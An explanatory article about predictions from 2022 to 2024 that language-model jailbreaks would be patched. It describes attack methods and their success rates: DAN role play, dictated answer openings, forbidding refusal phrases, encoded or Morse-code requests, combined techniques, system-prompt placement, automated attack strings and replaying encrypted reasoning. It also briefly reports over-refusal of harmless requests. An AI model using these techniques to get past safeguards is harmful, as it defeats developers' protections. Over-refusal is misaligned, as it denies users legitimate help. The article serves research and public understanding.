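# Predictions from 2022 to 2024 that language model jailbreaks would be patched away

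## What a jailbreak is, and what it would mean for jailbreaks to go away

A jailbreak is an input written to make a language model give an answer that its developer used training or filters to prevent. The practice spread with ChatGPT, which OpenAI released on 30 November 2022. Users posted working jailbreaks within a day. Over the next two years, developers, executives and researchers said, with varying confidence, that the problem was temporary because companies would patch jailbreaks or better models would resist them. A patch is a change to training or filters that stops a known jailbreak from working. "Jailbreaks will be patched" can mean at least five different things, and whether these people were right depends largely on which one they meant.

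In December 2022 a college student posted a prompt on Reddit that asked ChatGPT to play DAN, short for "do anything now", a character not bound by any rules. Within days, according to The Washington Post's *Meet ChatGPT’s evil twin, DAN* (2023), some users found that it had stopped working. Others reworded it until it worked again, which is the pattern the later argument was about. By February 2023 they had reached a version they called DAN 5.0. *Sidestepping ChatGPT’s guardrails ‘like a video game’ for jailbreak enthusiasts* (Metz, 2023) reported that another student was running a website that spring where visitors shared jailbreaks and voted them up or down. For *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) gathered 1,405 jailbreak prompts shared online between December 2022 and December 2023. An attack success rate is the share of attempts, or of harmful requests, on which an attack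 gets a harmful answer. Five of the prompts had a rate of 95% on both GPT-3.5, the model then behind ChatGPT, and its successor GPT-4.

### How a chat model comes to refuse

A language model is first trained to predict text, using a very large amount of writing. Safety training then teaches it which requests to refuse. OpenAI (2022) described the procedure when it launched ChatGPT. Human trainers wrote sample conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, and the model learned to imitate them. Trainers then ranked alternative answers to the same message. OpenAI used the rankings to build a reward model, a second model that scores an answer roughly as a trainer would, and adjusted ChatGPT over several rounds towards answers that scored well.

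This procedure gives the model a tendency to decline requests that resemble those for which trainers preferred a refusal, rather than a rule to look up. It doesn't remove what the model learned earlier about picking locks. OpenAI warned in its launch post that ChatGPT "will sometimes respond to harmful instructions". It also noted that the model was sensitive to wording more generally, and could claim not to know an answer, then give it correctly after a slight rephrasing.

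Developers therefore also put filters around the model. At launch, OpenAI used one to warn about or block some kinds of unsafe content, and expected it to miss some cases and flag some innocent ones. Developers now use safeguard classifiers, separate models that read inputs or outputs and block harmful ones. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, says the company sets its cybersecurity classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless. An attacker who gets slightly past the blocking threshold then still gets help only with requests that are probably harmless, but honest programmers run into refusals. Classifiers are also trained models, and Anthropic acknowledges that users can sometimes trick them.

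The best-known account of why learned refusals fail is *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023), which proposes two causes. One is competing objectives. Developers train the same model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and an attacker can write a request that makes these aims conflict. For instance, if the user dictates a cheerful opening for the answer, the model's training to follow instructions favours using it, and a refusal is unlikely to follow such an opening. To test this, Wei and colleagues replaced the cheerful opening with a neutral greeting, and the attack's success rate on GPT-4 fell from 22% to 6% of 32 harmful requests.

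The other cause is mismatched generalisation. The original training covers far more kinds of text than the safety training does, so a model can understand some inputs that it has never learned to refuse, such as text in a computer encoding. GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly could not follow encoded requests, but GPT-4 could, and it gave harmful answers to about a third of them. In this case, a gain in ability created a vulnerability that the weaker model did not have.

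This explanation is good but probably incomplete. Wei and colleagues could confirm it only indirectly, because they had no access to the training of the commercial models they tested. Two years later, *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still described it as a prominent hypothesis and the underlying reasons as insufficiently understood. Researchers continue to build on it. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) tests whether attacks that a model resists individually succeed when combined, as one would expect if safety training overfits to the patterns it has seen.

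### What counts as a jailbreak

The word comes from phones, where "jailbreaking" an iPhone meant getting around Apple's restrictions to install one's own apps. Some definitions for language models are broader than the one above. MITRE's *LLM Jailbreak*, an entry in a catalogue of attack techniques, includes changing the model's weights, which are the numbers set during training. The narrower definition is the useful one for predictions about patching, because a developer cannot patch a copy that someone else has downloaded and altered.

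Jailbreaks also differ in how much blocked content they unlock. A universal jailbreak gets harmful answers to many different requests, while a narrow one gets a single harmful reply or one kind of help. "Universal" refers to the range of requests, so a universal jailbreak for one model may not work on another. Anthropic also uses a milder category, the minor jailbreak, which gets past a classifier only for requests blocked as a precaution.

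Even with these distinctions, people can disagree about whether a jailbreak has occurred. In June 2026 the US government put export controls on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 after learning that Amazon researchers had got around its safeguards. According to the security specialist Katie Moussouris, quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog, the model had refused to review some code for security issues but complied when the researchers asked it to fix the code. Moussouris thought the model was working as intended, because defenders need it to repair bugs. Anthropic called the behaviour borderline but trained a new classifier to block it. Whether something counts as a jailbreak depends on what the developer has decided to prohibit, so the number of jailbreaks changes when the developer's rules change.

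A jailbreak can succeed without causing harm, because a model can break its developer's rules and still give useless instructions. Wei and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the answer addressed the forbidden request, and did not grade the answer's accuracy.

### Prompt injection is a different attack

A jailbreak is a user's attempt to defeat the developer's rules. In a prompt injection, as the term is used here, a third party takes over a model working for someone else by hiding instructions in material the model will read, such as a web page or an email. Mark Riedl, a professor at the Georgia Institute of Technology, gave Metz a harmless example. He added a false detail about his friends to his own web page in white text on a white background. A day or two later Microsoft's Bing chatbot repeated it, which would have deceived anyone who had asked about Riedl in good faith.

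People often confused jailbreaking with prompt injection. Willison (2024), who coined "prompt injection", complained in March of that year that he kept seeing the term used for jailbreaking. Under his definitions, which maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* reproduces, prompt injection requires a program that joins a developer's trusted instructions to untrusted text, while jailbreaking targets the safety filters in the model itself. Some cases are borderline. The Washington Post used "prompt injection" for a user who got Bing's chatbot to disclose its confidential instructions. This arguably fits his definition, since what a user types is also untrusted text, although no third party was involved.

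The distinction between jailbreaks and prompt injections matters for scoring forecasts because the two attacks have different victims and are tested separately. Anthropic reported in May 2025 that Claude Opus 4, with safeguards switched on, withstood 89% of the prompt injections in one test. That figure does not measure how often a determined user could talk the same model into giving a forbidden answer.

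### Five claims in one sentence

Someone who said that jailbreaks would be patched could have meant any of the following.

1. *Developers will fix known jailbreaks one at a time.* Somebody posts a prompt, the company adjusts its training or filters, and the prompt stops working. The earliest forecasts, from December 2022, were about this. It concerns attacks that already exist, and the supply of new ones is a separate matter. When researchers found a way to generate attacks automatically, Schneier on Security's *Automatically Finding Prompt Injection Attacks* (2023) observed that OpenAI could patch the published example, but that nobody knew how to patch such weaknesses in general.

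2. *Each new model will be harder to jailbreak.* This compares one release with the next, so it needs a yardstick. Hours of expert work and attack success rate are both reasonable, and they can point in opposite directions.

3. *Users will stop needing jailbreaks.* This is about demand. Riedl used a jailbreak to get a basketball prediction out of ChatGPT, and the student who ran the jailbreak website used them for better imitations of Hemingway. If a company loosens its rules, people like these have no reason to break them, even if the model is exactly as breakable as before.

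4. *Smarter models will recognise jailbreaks.* Here the claim is about the cause of the improvement. A more capable model is supposed to see through a trick as an alert person would, without a separate fix for each one. Wei and colleagues argued against relying on this, because a growing range of abilities also gives attackers more to work with.

5. *The problem will be solved outright.* No method, old or new, will work often enough to matter. This is much the strongest of the five, and a single reliable universal jailbreak is enough to refute it.

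Jailbreaks can go away in one sense and persist in another, as an invented case shows. A company releases a chatbot in January, and by June its users have posted 200 jailbreaks, the best of which works on nine harmful requests in ten. In July the company releases a successor, and all 200 old prompts fail when testers try them on it. An expert who broke the January model in ten minutes needs two days to break the new one. The method she finds also works on nine requests in ten, and somebody leaks it to a forum where anyone can copy it.

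The prediction that the company would fix known jailbreaks was entirely right, but the prediction that jailbreaks would be solved was wrong. The prediction that the new model would be harder to break was right if measured by how long an expert needed but, once the leak was out, wrong if measured by the success rate of the best available attack. The case does not settle whether smarter models recognise jailbreaks, since the 200 failures might reflect better judgement in the model or only a filter that had learned 200 patterns. It also does not show how many users still wanted a jailbreak.

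Wei and colleagues tested Claude v1.3, an Anthropic model from April 2023 that had apparently learned to refuse harmful role play. Such a fix is a form of adversarial training, in which developers add successful attacks to the training data so that the model learns to refuse them. Every role-play attack failed on Claude v1.3, including one that succeeded on 75% of the requests with GPT-4. Yet for each of the 32 harmful requests in the test, at least one other attack succeeded. The model also refused a harmless question written as role play, which suggests that it had learned to avoid the role-play format as much as the harmful content.

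A more recent test, described in the *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK government's AI Security Institute, compared two leading systems, released six months apart, on requests for help with biological misuse. An expert took ten minutes to find and apply a universal jailbreak on one system and more than seven hours on the other. This large gain supports predictions that jailbreaking would get harder, but not that it would be solved, because the institute had found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested. Anthropic's reply to the Amazon finding also reported progress without a complete solution. Its new classifier blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but the company held that making any model fully robust is "probably impossible".

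### Four questions to put to a prediction

To score a prediction about jailbreaks, we need to know what would have proved it wrong. Four questions help determine this.

Does it name a date? A forecast without one can be late indefinitely and never wrong.

A prediction that jailbreaks will go away is easier to judge if it names a threshold, meaning a measurable level at which the speaker would agree that this had happened. "Much harder" is not a threshold. Percentages, including those OpenAI published for GPT-4, can mislead if they give only a relative reduction, which is the fall in a rate as a percentage of the old rate. A drop from 50% to 10% and a drop from 1% to 0.2% are both relative reductions of 80%, but the remaining rate is 50 times higher in the first case. The field still lacks a common measure of how serious a jailbreak is. In July 2026 Anthropic proposed a draft scale for cybersecurity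 jailbreaks that scores the capability an attacker gains, how broad that gain is, how much effort it takes to turn it into an attack, and how easy the technique is to find. People making predictions in 2023 had no such scale to refer to.

The meaning of a prediction that jailbreaks will go away depends on the kind of attacker it covers. A model may be safe from a teenager who pastes in a prompt from a forum but vulnerable to a specialist with a free week or a program that tries thousands of variations. These differences can also shrink, because once a specialist publishes a method, less skilled attackers can use it too.

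A prediction that jailbreaks would be patched away is easier to judge if it gives a probability. Readers can't tell from "will" or "should" whether the speaker was 60% or 99% confident, and a forecast that fails at 60% confidence is a much smaller mistake than one that fails at 99%.

In April 2023, Riedl predicted "sort of a race" in which "some of these jailbreaks will cease working, and new ones will be found". He was describing fixes made one at a time with no final solution, and that is what has happened since. But he didn't specify a date, a threshold, a kind of attacker or a probability, and it is hard to think of anything plausible that could have happened in the following year to prove him wrong.

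## The claim that developers could fix jailbreaks one at a time

Riedl predicted a race in April 2023, but people had been arguing about who would win it since the week of ChatGPT's release four months earlier. Some well-informed participants thought the developers would win.

### Forecasts from December 2022

Soon after ChatGPT's release, a writer collected the first jailbreaks in a post on an online forum, which started a long discussion. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, thought OpenAI had made a serious effort at safety but lacked people with a talent for breaking things. Another participant found this implausible, because the attacks were easy to find and OpenAI's launch post had warned about harmful instructions. This participant thought the company probably knew its safeguards could be bypassed and released ChatGPT anyway. Someone else asked why AI companies, after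 several years of embarrassment, still could not reliably keep a model off certain subjects or stop it from making up answers.

Two of the replies contained forecasts. In one, a participant who was apparently an OpenAI researcher expected that making a model robust to jailbreaks, "enough so for practical purposes", would be easier than stopping it from making things up. A model makes things up because its original training rewards plausible text, and trainers need a great many examples to correct this, partly because they often can't tell which facts the model has learned. Teaching it to refuse should take fewer examples. The hard part would be producing attacks strong enough to train against. The same participant hoped that once developers had mostly fixed jailbreaking, nobody would conclude that much smarter models would be as easy to control, which suggests that the participant expected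 developers to mostly fix it.

The other, shorter forecast was that researchers would solve the problem of censoring specific topics, although training on attacks was expensive and gave the model something harder to learn. The forecaster thought OpenAI had probably spent little on the problem so far, since a smarter model would earn it more money than a more obedient one. The forecaster also hoped that simple fixes would fail, because researchers would then have to develop methods that might work on a deliberately treacherous AI.

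Neither forecast included a date or a probability. "For practical purposes" is a rough threshold, but a company that wants to avoid bad headlines can tolerate far more failures than one that wants to keep weapons advice from terrorists.

A blogger writing that same month was gloomier about AI but more specific about who could still jailbreak a model. The blogger predicted that OpenAI would train away the failures users had found, and that in a few months or years ChatGPT might reach the usual standard of computer security, which an intelligence agency and a few obsessives can defeat while everyone else uses the product as intended. The blogger also gave a reason to doubt that the failures would ever reach zero. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had tried to train a model to write stories without violence, and needed about 6,000 examples of bad output to halve the failure rate.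 Perhaps another 6,000 would halve it again. At that pace, a model that fails half the time would need about 36,000 examples before it failed less than 1% of the time, and some failures would remain however many more the developer added.

The best objection to patching came from a commenter on the forum, apparently Yudkowsky, who explained why a fix for the usual way of asking a forbidden question might not stop someone who asks for a poem on the same subject. A language model's abilities depend on many parts of the network, so removing one takes large changes. The model more easily learns a small rule against using the ability in a particular situation. The ability remains, and users can get around the rule with less effort than developers spent adding it, even though the developers have more time and better access. The commenter conceded that nobody could look inside a network closely enough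 to check this explanation.

Some evidence came within days. On 5 December, a blogger who writes as aizi retried the methods people had posted, mostly by asking how to hotwire a car. Telling ChatGPT to switch to an unsafe mode had worked on 4 December. In the test, the model replied that it had only a default mode, but a longer version of the prompt still got it to switch. Asking for a poem, a rap or a dialogue sometimes worked. Telling the model to ignore the content filter no longer seemed to work.

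This looks like patching, although the evidence is weak. ChatGPT chooses its words partly at random, so a prompt can fail once and work on the next attempt. One forum participant found that pressing the "try again" button was often enough. aizi made few attempts with each method and could not see what OpenAI had changed, if anything. But another participant had independently noticed that several prompts, copied word for word, no longer worked.

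### How developers turn an attack into a patch

OpenAI updated ChatGPT several times that winter. MIT Technology Review, in a passage that Willison (2023) quoted on 5 March, reported that the company's researchers were using adversarial training to deal with jailbreaks. They had one chatbot write text meant to make another break its rules, and added the successful attacks to ChatGPT's training data.

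The developer has to pair each attack with a good answer, usually a refusal, because the attack alone doesn't show the model how to respond. Training then adjusts the model's weights slightly to make that answer more likely after that input. Ideally, the change carries over to similar inputs. The developer tests the updated model, releases it and repeats the process with attacks that still work.

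An automated attacker can run continuously and find weaknesses before the public does. How much it finds depends on how inventive its attacks are. When Wei and colleagues asked models to devise ways of disguising a forbidden request, Claude rediscovered a standard computer encoding, and GPT-4 came up with Spanish in which look-alike numbers and symbols replace letters. A developer can therefore use a chatbot to find disguises that no trainer thought of. Outsiders can do the same, which is why Wei and colleagues expected an arms race.

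Besides adding filters, developers can act against users. OpenAI told Rachel Metz in April 2023 that it would warn people who repeatedly sent prompts that broke its policies, and might suspend or ban them. Banning a user doesn't stop the same prompt from working for others.

### What the companies said in 2023

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described public attacks as part of the plan. In a post that spring, which Wei and colleagues cite, he called GPT-4's exposure to hostile users "a great practice run for practical AI alignment". He was encouraged by the degree of alignment so far and by the engineering process OpenAI was developing to deal with problems. By early April he had also reposted a message about jailbreaks by Alex Albert, the student behind the jailbreak website. He wrote that OpenAI was considering a bounty programme, which would pay people for reporting flaws, or a network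 of red-teamers, who attack a system on purpose to find its failures before others do. He added that letting the public do some of this work was one reason the company released its models.

Brockman was confident in the repair process and expected the stakes to rise a great deal, but he did not say that jailbreaks would end. Anthropic was similarly careful when it announced Claude v1.3 on 18 April. It called the model "safer and less susceptible to adversarial attacks", comparing it with the previous version without promising anything about the next.

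OpenAI made its most ambitious statement in July 2023, after Zico Kolter of Carnegie Mellon University and his colleagues published a way to generate jailbreaks automatically. According to Fast Company's *Computer scientists claim to have discovered ‘unlimited’ ways to jailbreak ChatGPT*, the company said it was developing "a general and agile way to fix model weaknesses" that newly discovered attacks reveal. "General" might mean that a single fix would stop a whole class of attacks, including ones nobody had yet tried, or that a standard procedure could repair any weakness once somebody had found it. The second reading fits better with "agile" and with the mention of newly discovered attacks. If it is correct, OpenAI expected new jailbreaks to keep coming and was promising to deal with them quickly.

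Other company representatives promised even less that month. In Cade Metz's (2023) New York Times article on the same research, Michael Sellitto of Anthropic said that the company was looking for ways to block such attacks and that "there is more work to be done". A Google spokesman said the company would keep improving its guardrails. Nobody said how robust the company expected its models to become, or by when.

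"There is no obvious solution," Kolter told Cade Metz. He said anyone with the method could produce as many attacks as they liked in a short time. He had warned the companies before publishing, which let them block the exact attacks in the paper. "We have thousands of these," he said of the unpublished ones, in a remark Fast Company quoted from Wired. Researchers had also tried for nearly a decade, without success, to stop similar attacks on image-recognition systems.

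Both sides' actual claims were correct. Developers updated their chatbots to resist the published attacks, as Science News' *AI chatbots can be tricked into misbehaving. Can scientists stop it?* reported around January 2024. The article called the result a game of whack-a-mole and quoted the computer scientist Bo Li as saying that "it's never possible to patch every hole". In June 2026 Willison quoted three researchers, Charles Ye, Jasmine Cui and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who expected defence against prompt injection to remain "a perpetual whack-a-mole game" unless models learn to identify whose words they are processing.

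Fixing jailbreaks one at a time can eliminate them only if developers find attacks faster than other people invent them, each fix also stops close variants of the attack, and the fixes still work when a new model replaces the old one.

### Finding attacks faster than people invent them

In 2023 developers often learned about jailbreaks from social media. Rumman Chowdhury, who had helped to introduce rewards for finding flaws in algorithms, complained of a "scattershot approach" in Fortune's *White House is working with hackers to jailbreak ChatGPT's safeguards* (2023). She said that somebody would find a flaw, it would spread on Twitter, and whether the company fixed it might depend on how bad it was or how influential the person complaining was. Developers would not learn about a jailbreak this way if the attacker told nobody.

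Attackers also outnumbered developers. One participant in the December 2022 discussion pointed out that earlier software had been written and broken by small groups of programmers. Anyone who could talk a sibling into something could attack a chatbot, and could see immediately how it responded to each attempt. Before ChatGPT's release, Anthropic had recruited 324 crowd workers to attack its own models, but its staff then found, by informal experiment, a class of role-play attacks that did not appear in the workers' data. This gives some support to the view that a company can discover such attacks internally, but it also shows how easily a large, organised effort can miss them.

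As long as people keep posting new jailbreaks, fixing them faster only shortens the list of those that work, and an attacker needs just one. Shen and colleagues collected 1,405 prompts, or between three and four a day. If every prompt worked when it was posted and developers took a week to fix each, about 25 would have been working at any given moment. To bring the average below one, developers would have had to fix each prompt in six or seven hours. The real figures were surely different, since some of the prompts must have been rewordings of others and not all of them worked.

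Developers did not always fix even famous jailbreaks quickly. On 13 April 2023, Wei and colleagues picked four prompts from the top of Albert's public website. Three of the four got harmful answers from GPT-4 on at least half of the 32 test requests. OpenAI almost certainly knew about the site, since Brockman had reposted its founder. The company may have still been working on a fix, or it may have judged the prompts too harmless to hurry. According to a speaker in the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, the ten-minute jailbreak in the UK AI Security Institute's comparison apparently also relied on a public attack that the testers already knew about.

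Developers are better at fixing jailbreaks when a researcher privately reports a specific flaw. In August 2026 Willison described an attack on the hidden reasoning of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The companies send this reasoning to customers in encrypted form, and researchers found they could give it to a weaker model from the same company and jailbreak that model into writing it out. They reported the problem, all the companies acknowledged it, and the attack then stopped working. It depended on models in the same family sharing an encryption key, which was easier for the companies to fix than a jailbreak that relies on persuasion.

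### Whether a patch stops the variants

If each repair also stopped a few hundred similar attacks, developers might eventually run out of attacks to fix. This is the most important of the three conditions, and developers have had some success with it. Claude v1.3's resistance to role play extended to all four prompts from Albert's site, except that the prompt that also demands a rant succeeded on three of the 32 requests. The text of the paper, however, reports no successes for role play. On GPT-4 the same prompt worked half the time.

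The protection did not reach far beyond role play. One of the prompts from the site asks the model to play an evil confidant. By the time of the test, GPT-4 refused it on every request, so anyone retrying it would have thought it was fixed. Wei and colleagues then moved the text to the system prompt, where businesses that build on GPT-4 write their own instructions. There it worked on 53% of the requests, so GPT-4 would often obey the same text it had learned to refuse elsewhere. They treated this as a side test because ordinary ChatGPT users had no access to the system prompt.

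Combinations are a larger problem because they can succeed where each technique fails alone. Wei and colleagues combined three simple techniques: dictating the start of the answer, forbidding the usual phrases of refusal, and encoding the request. Used separately on Claude v1.3, these got harmful answers to none, 5 and 12 of the 32 requests, respectively. Together they got harmful answers to 21. The separate successes cover at most 17 requests, so at least four of the 21 had resisted every technique used alone. A developer who tested the three techniques separately could find one completely harmless and misjudge what it adds to the other two.

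Developers can hardly test every combination of techniques. Ten techniques need ten tests if tried singly, but there are 1,013 ways to combine two or more of them, even without changing the wording. Wei and colleagues suggested that this might make combinations the hardest attacks to defend against. Their strongest combination worked on 94% of the original requests with GPT-4. It did almost as well, at 93%, on a second set of 317 requests that they had not looked at while designing it.

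Wei and colleagues proposed two causes of jailbreaks, which explain why a patch tends to be narrow. When the cause is mismatched generalisation, a patch extends safety training to a few more inputs. The model still understands many inputs that the training doesn't cover, so an attacker has many other formats to try.

When competing objectives cause a jailbreak, a patch has to work against the rest of the training. OpenAI built GPT-4 on the method of an earlier model, InstructGPT. When developers train such a model on human preferences, the training objective combines three terms: a reward for answers that people prefer, a penalty for drifting from the model's earlier behaviour, and credit for still predicting ordinary text well. A patch changes the reward on some inputs, but the other two terms still favour the earlier behaviour, including continuing smoothly from whatever came before. Wei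 and colleagues concluded that training against specific attacks was insufficient and that the conflict was inherent in the method, so a larger model trained the same way would have it too. Their evidence is indirect and dates from the spring of 2023, but their explanation of why the patches of that period let some attacks through is still convincing.

Developers could widen a patch, but only up to a point. Someone in the December 2022 discussion described a user who claims to own a chemical factory and asks which of its chemicals drug makers might want to steal. A person can see what the user is probably after. But if the developer trains the model to refuse everything on the subject, it can't help police, chemistry students or real factory owners who ask about it. A narrow patch would let the next variant through, so the developer has to choose something in between without knowing who is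 asking.

Filters have the same difficulty. The automatically generated attacks of July 2023 contained strings of gibberish, and on 1 September Tom Goldstein of the University of Maryland and his colleagues published a defence that detected them by looking for text that seemed too random. On 23 October another group posted a way to generate attacks in readable language that passed the test. Science News, which reported both developments, also describes a defence with a mathematical guarantee. It systematically deletes pieces of the prompt until only the original harmful request remains, which the model can then recognise and refuse. The guarantee applies only when the prompt is short, because long prompts take too much time to check, and when the attacker has added text without rewriting the request itself.

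Developers also cannot easily judge which attacks are close variants of each other. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell studied attacks written in the style of a model's own private reasoning. In the experiment that Willison quotes, they reworded the text to look less like such reasoning while keeping its meaning the same to a human reader. The attacks' average success rate fell from 61% to 10%. The rewording helped the defender in this case. But if a change that people barely notice can affect a model this much, a developer who trains a model against ten versions of an attack has little reason to be confident that it will resist an eleventh.

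### Whether a patch lasts

A patch in the training data does not carry over automatically to the next model. The developer has to include the old attacks when training the new model and check that it resists them. OpenAI seems to have done something like this with the evil-confidant prompt, which had worked on the original model behind ChatGPT. When Rachel Metz wrote about the prompt in April 2023, it appeared to work only occasionally on GPT-4, and in tests by Wei and colleagues it failed every time unless they put it in the system prompt. The best prompt from Albert's site held up better, with its success rate falling from 97% on GPT-3.5 Turbo to 75% on GPT-4. Outsiders can't tell whether such drops come from specific patches or from better safety training in general.

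Developers sometimes leave known jailbreaks unfixed. Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026), in *Security Stress Test*, found that a publicly known jailbreak for one model from the Chinese company DeepSeek still worked, unchanged, on a later one. They could not tell whether DeepSeek had tried to fix it and failed or had not tried, so the finding is better evidence about the company's priorities than about how long patches last.

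Fixing a new model also doesn't protect the old models that customers still use. In the attack on hidden reasoning, the easiest target was Claude Haiku 4.5, which still let developers write the opening words of the model's answer, a convenient way to start a jailbreak. According to Willison, Anthropic had removed that feature from its 4.6 models. But a newer model's reasoning could be replayed into the older one, so jailbreaking the older model could expose it.

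Anthropic can change or withdraw an old model that runs on its own computers. DeepSeek publishes its models' weights for anyone to download, and as Struppek and colleagues point out, a developer cannot patch downloaded copies after release. The developer can release a better model, but people who want the jailbreak can keep the old one.

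## What GPT-4's launch figures measured

Until March 2023, outsiders who wanted to know whether OpenAI's repairs were adding up had to retry old prompts by hand and guess what had changed. When the company released GPT-4 on 14 March, it published measurements of its own. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) makes three comparisons with GPT-3.5:

- GPT-4's tendency to respond to requests for disallowed content, meaning content that OpenAI's usage policy forbids, was 82% lower.
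- GPT-4 answered sensitive requests, such as those about medical advice or self-harm, in line with OpenAI's policies 29% more often.
- On RealToxicityPrompts, a public dataset of about 100,000 sentence fragments from the web, GPT-4 produced toxic text 0.73% of the time and GPT-3.5 did so 6.48% of the time.

OpenAI based its well-known 82% figure on how often the model answered a fixed set of forbidden requests. Some readers mistook it for a measure of resistance to jailbreaks.

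### The prompts behind the figures

OpenAI's staff wrote tests for categories such as hate speech, self-harm advice and illicit advice. Each test used prompts meant to draw out one kind of content, and classifiers and people judged whether the answers contained it. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, a companion document on the model's risks, calls the prompts "challenging", but the company did not publish them. It built the tests to compare successive versions of the model quickly, and aimed them at the areas it was trying to fix. That makes sense as engineering, but it also means the tests probably showed more improvement than a test of areas nobody at OpenAI had thought about would have.

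The examples in the technical report suggest what the prompts were like. In one, the user asks in a single plain sentence how to make a bomb. An early version of GPT-4 gave a general overview, and the launch version refused. In another, the user asks where to find cheap cigarettes. The early version refused, and the launch version listed some options. OpenAI used the cigarette example to illustrate its figure for sensitive requests, so a model could apparently fail that test by refusing too much. Part of the 29% may therefore reflect a greater willingness to answer.

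A chart in the report compares how often GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and an older model, text-davinci-003, behaved incorrectly, with separate bars for sensitive and disallowed prompts. GPT-4's rates are much lower than those of the other two. But the 82% is a relative reduction, and the text doesn't give the starting rate, so GPT-4's remaining rate can't be calculated from it. If GPT-3.5 gave bad answers to 50% of the disallowed requests, which is the top of the chart's axis, GPT-4 gave them to 9%. If GPT-3.5 gave them to 5%, GPT-4 gave them to 0.9%.

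The 29% figure allows a similar estimate if it is also a relative change. GPT-3.5 must have mishandled at least about 22% of the sensitive requests, because a 29% increase on a success rate above about 78% would exceed 100%. If GPT-3.5 mishandled half of them, GPT-4 still mishandled about 35%.

The toxicity figures are easier to interpret because OpenAI gave both rates. Toxic completions fell by 89%, from about one in 15 to one in 137. But the test measures how often the model turns offensive when it continues the beginning of a sentence, without anyone trying to make it break its rules.

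### How OpenAI trained GPT-4 to refuse

OpenAI first trained GPT-4 on human rankings, as it had with ChatGPT. The resulting model sometimes gave advice on committing crimes and sometimes refused harmless requests. OpenAI attributed this partly to gaps in its instructions to the people doing the ranking. To fill them, it used GPT-4 itself as a grader, in a setup it called a rule-based reward model.

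During training, the model answers a prompt. A separate GPT-4 classifier receives the answer, usually the prompt as well, and a set of rules that a person has written as a multiple-choice question. It picks the option that fits the answer. A simple version has four options: a refusal in the style OpenAI wants, a refusal in a style it doesn't want, an answer containing disallowed content, and a safe answer that isn't a refusal. OpenAI turns the choice into an additional reward for the model.

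OpenAI rewards the model for refusing harmful requests and for answering requests the company knows are safe. It also had its models rewrite forbidden requests into harmless ones that were as similar as possible, and used the grader to check that GPT-4 did not refuse these. This should teach the model where the boundary lies, which a large number of obviously bad requests would not.

The rules could be very specific. One set in the system card has 18 options, and the first covers only a brief apology that starts with "I", gives no reasons and doesn't mention OpenAI's policies. Training can reward only behaviour that the model sometimes produces, so OpenAI also added sample refusals in the desired style to an earlier stage of training.

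Most of the training prompts came from consenting users, and OpenAI sorted them using filters and human reviewers. It added prompts from red-teamers, public and internal datasets, and language models. The resulting refusals reflected what people had asked and were likely to work best on requests similar to those OpenAI had collected. OpenAI's test prompts may also have been similar to its training prompts.

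Some of GPT-4's training targeted jailbreaks. OpenAI had people try to get around the model's refusals and rank the answers they got, then trained the model on those rankings. OpenAI said this made the model more robust but did "not fully solve the problem". None of the three headline figures measures the effect of this training separately.

### Many attempts instead of one

An attacker who tries many times can have a good chance of succeeding even if each attempt rarely works. Suppose that 5% of attempts get a forbidden answer from a model. This rate is hypothetical, since OpenAI did not give GPT-3.5's. The chance that 20 attempts all fail is 0.95²⁰, or 36%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 64%. In general, if each attempt has probability *p* of success, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. An 82% cut reduces the rate per attempt from 5% to 0.9%.

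| Attempts | Chance of at least one success at 5% per attempt | Chance of at least one success at 0.9% per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.9% |
| 20 | 64% | 17% |
| 100 | 99% | 60% |

After the cut, the attacker needs about 114 attempts to get back to a 64% chance of success. That protects well against someone who types each attempt by hand and gives up after ten, but much less against someone who automates them. OpenAI launched GPT-4 for developers at 3 cents per thousand tokens (words or parts of words) of input and 6 cents per thousand of output. At 200 tokens of input and 500 of output per attempt, 114 attempts would have cost about $4. The default usage limits would have let a customer finish them in about two minutes.

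The calculation assumes that attempts are independent, so that each has the same chance of success whatever happened on the others. Real attempts can break this assumption in either direction. For example, a 5% success rate might come from a model that always answers five requests in a hundred and never answers the other 95. Repeating one of those 95 would never work, so the calculation would overstate the danger.

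People who adapt usually do better than a test with a fixed set of prompts suggests. They read a refusal, change whatever seems to have caused it and try again, so their chances can improve as they go. They can also copy what has worked for others, and once they have a universal jailbreak, their next forbidden request may succeed on the first attempt. The test leaves all this out because nobody rewrites a prompt after the model refuses it.

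OpenAI used automated systems and human reviewers to look for users who kept sending forbidden requests. A user who needs 114 attempts is easier to catch than one who needs 20, so the 82% cut was more useful with monitoring than without it.

### OpenAI's caveats, and how people read the figure

OpenAI acknowledged most of these limits. It wrote in the technical report that its changes made bad behaviour harder to produce but that jailbreaks "still exist". As long as they did, it said, developers should add safeguards at deployment, such as monitoring for abuse and a way to improve the model quickly. In the launch post, it said that system messages, another name for system prompts, were the easiest way to jailbreak the model. The system card shows a system message attack working on the launch version, along with a prompt for the model to play its own opposite.

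OpenAI also acknowledged in the card that fine-tuning does not remove the model's underlying ability to produce harmful content. According to another passage, GPT-4 sometimes accepted image requests written in Morse code that it refused in English. OpenAI must have added that passage after the launch, because it mentions DALL-E 3, a later image generator.

None of these documents predicts that jailbreaks will end. OpenAI came closest when it said that as AI systems grew riskier, it would become critical for safeguards to reach "extremely high degrees of reliability". It gave no date or number and did not say that it expected to succeed.

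Some of the press repeated the caveats. Pirate Wires (2023) told readers the day after the launch that they could still jailbreak the model, "but it's much harder now", and quoted OpenAI's admission. Others took the 82% as a rise in censorship, as in a thread on the forum TexAgs titled *GPT-4 releases today and of course it has 82% more censorship*. But an 82% fall in forbidden answers can mean a much smaller rise in refusals. If GPT-3.5 had refused 95% of the forbidden requests, GPT-4 would have refused 99.1%, about 4% more.

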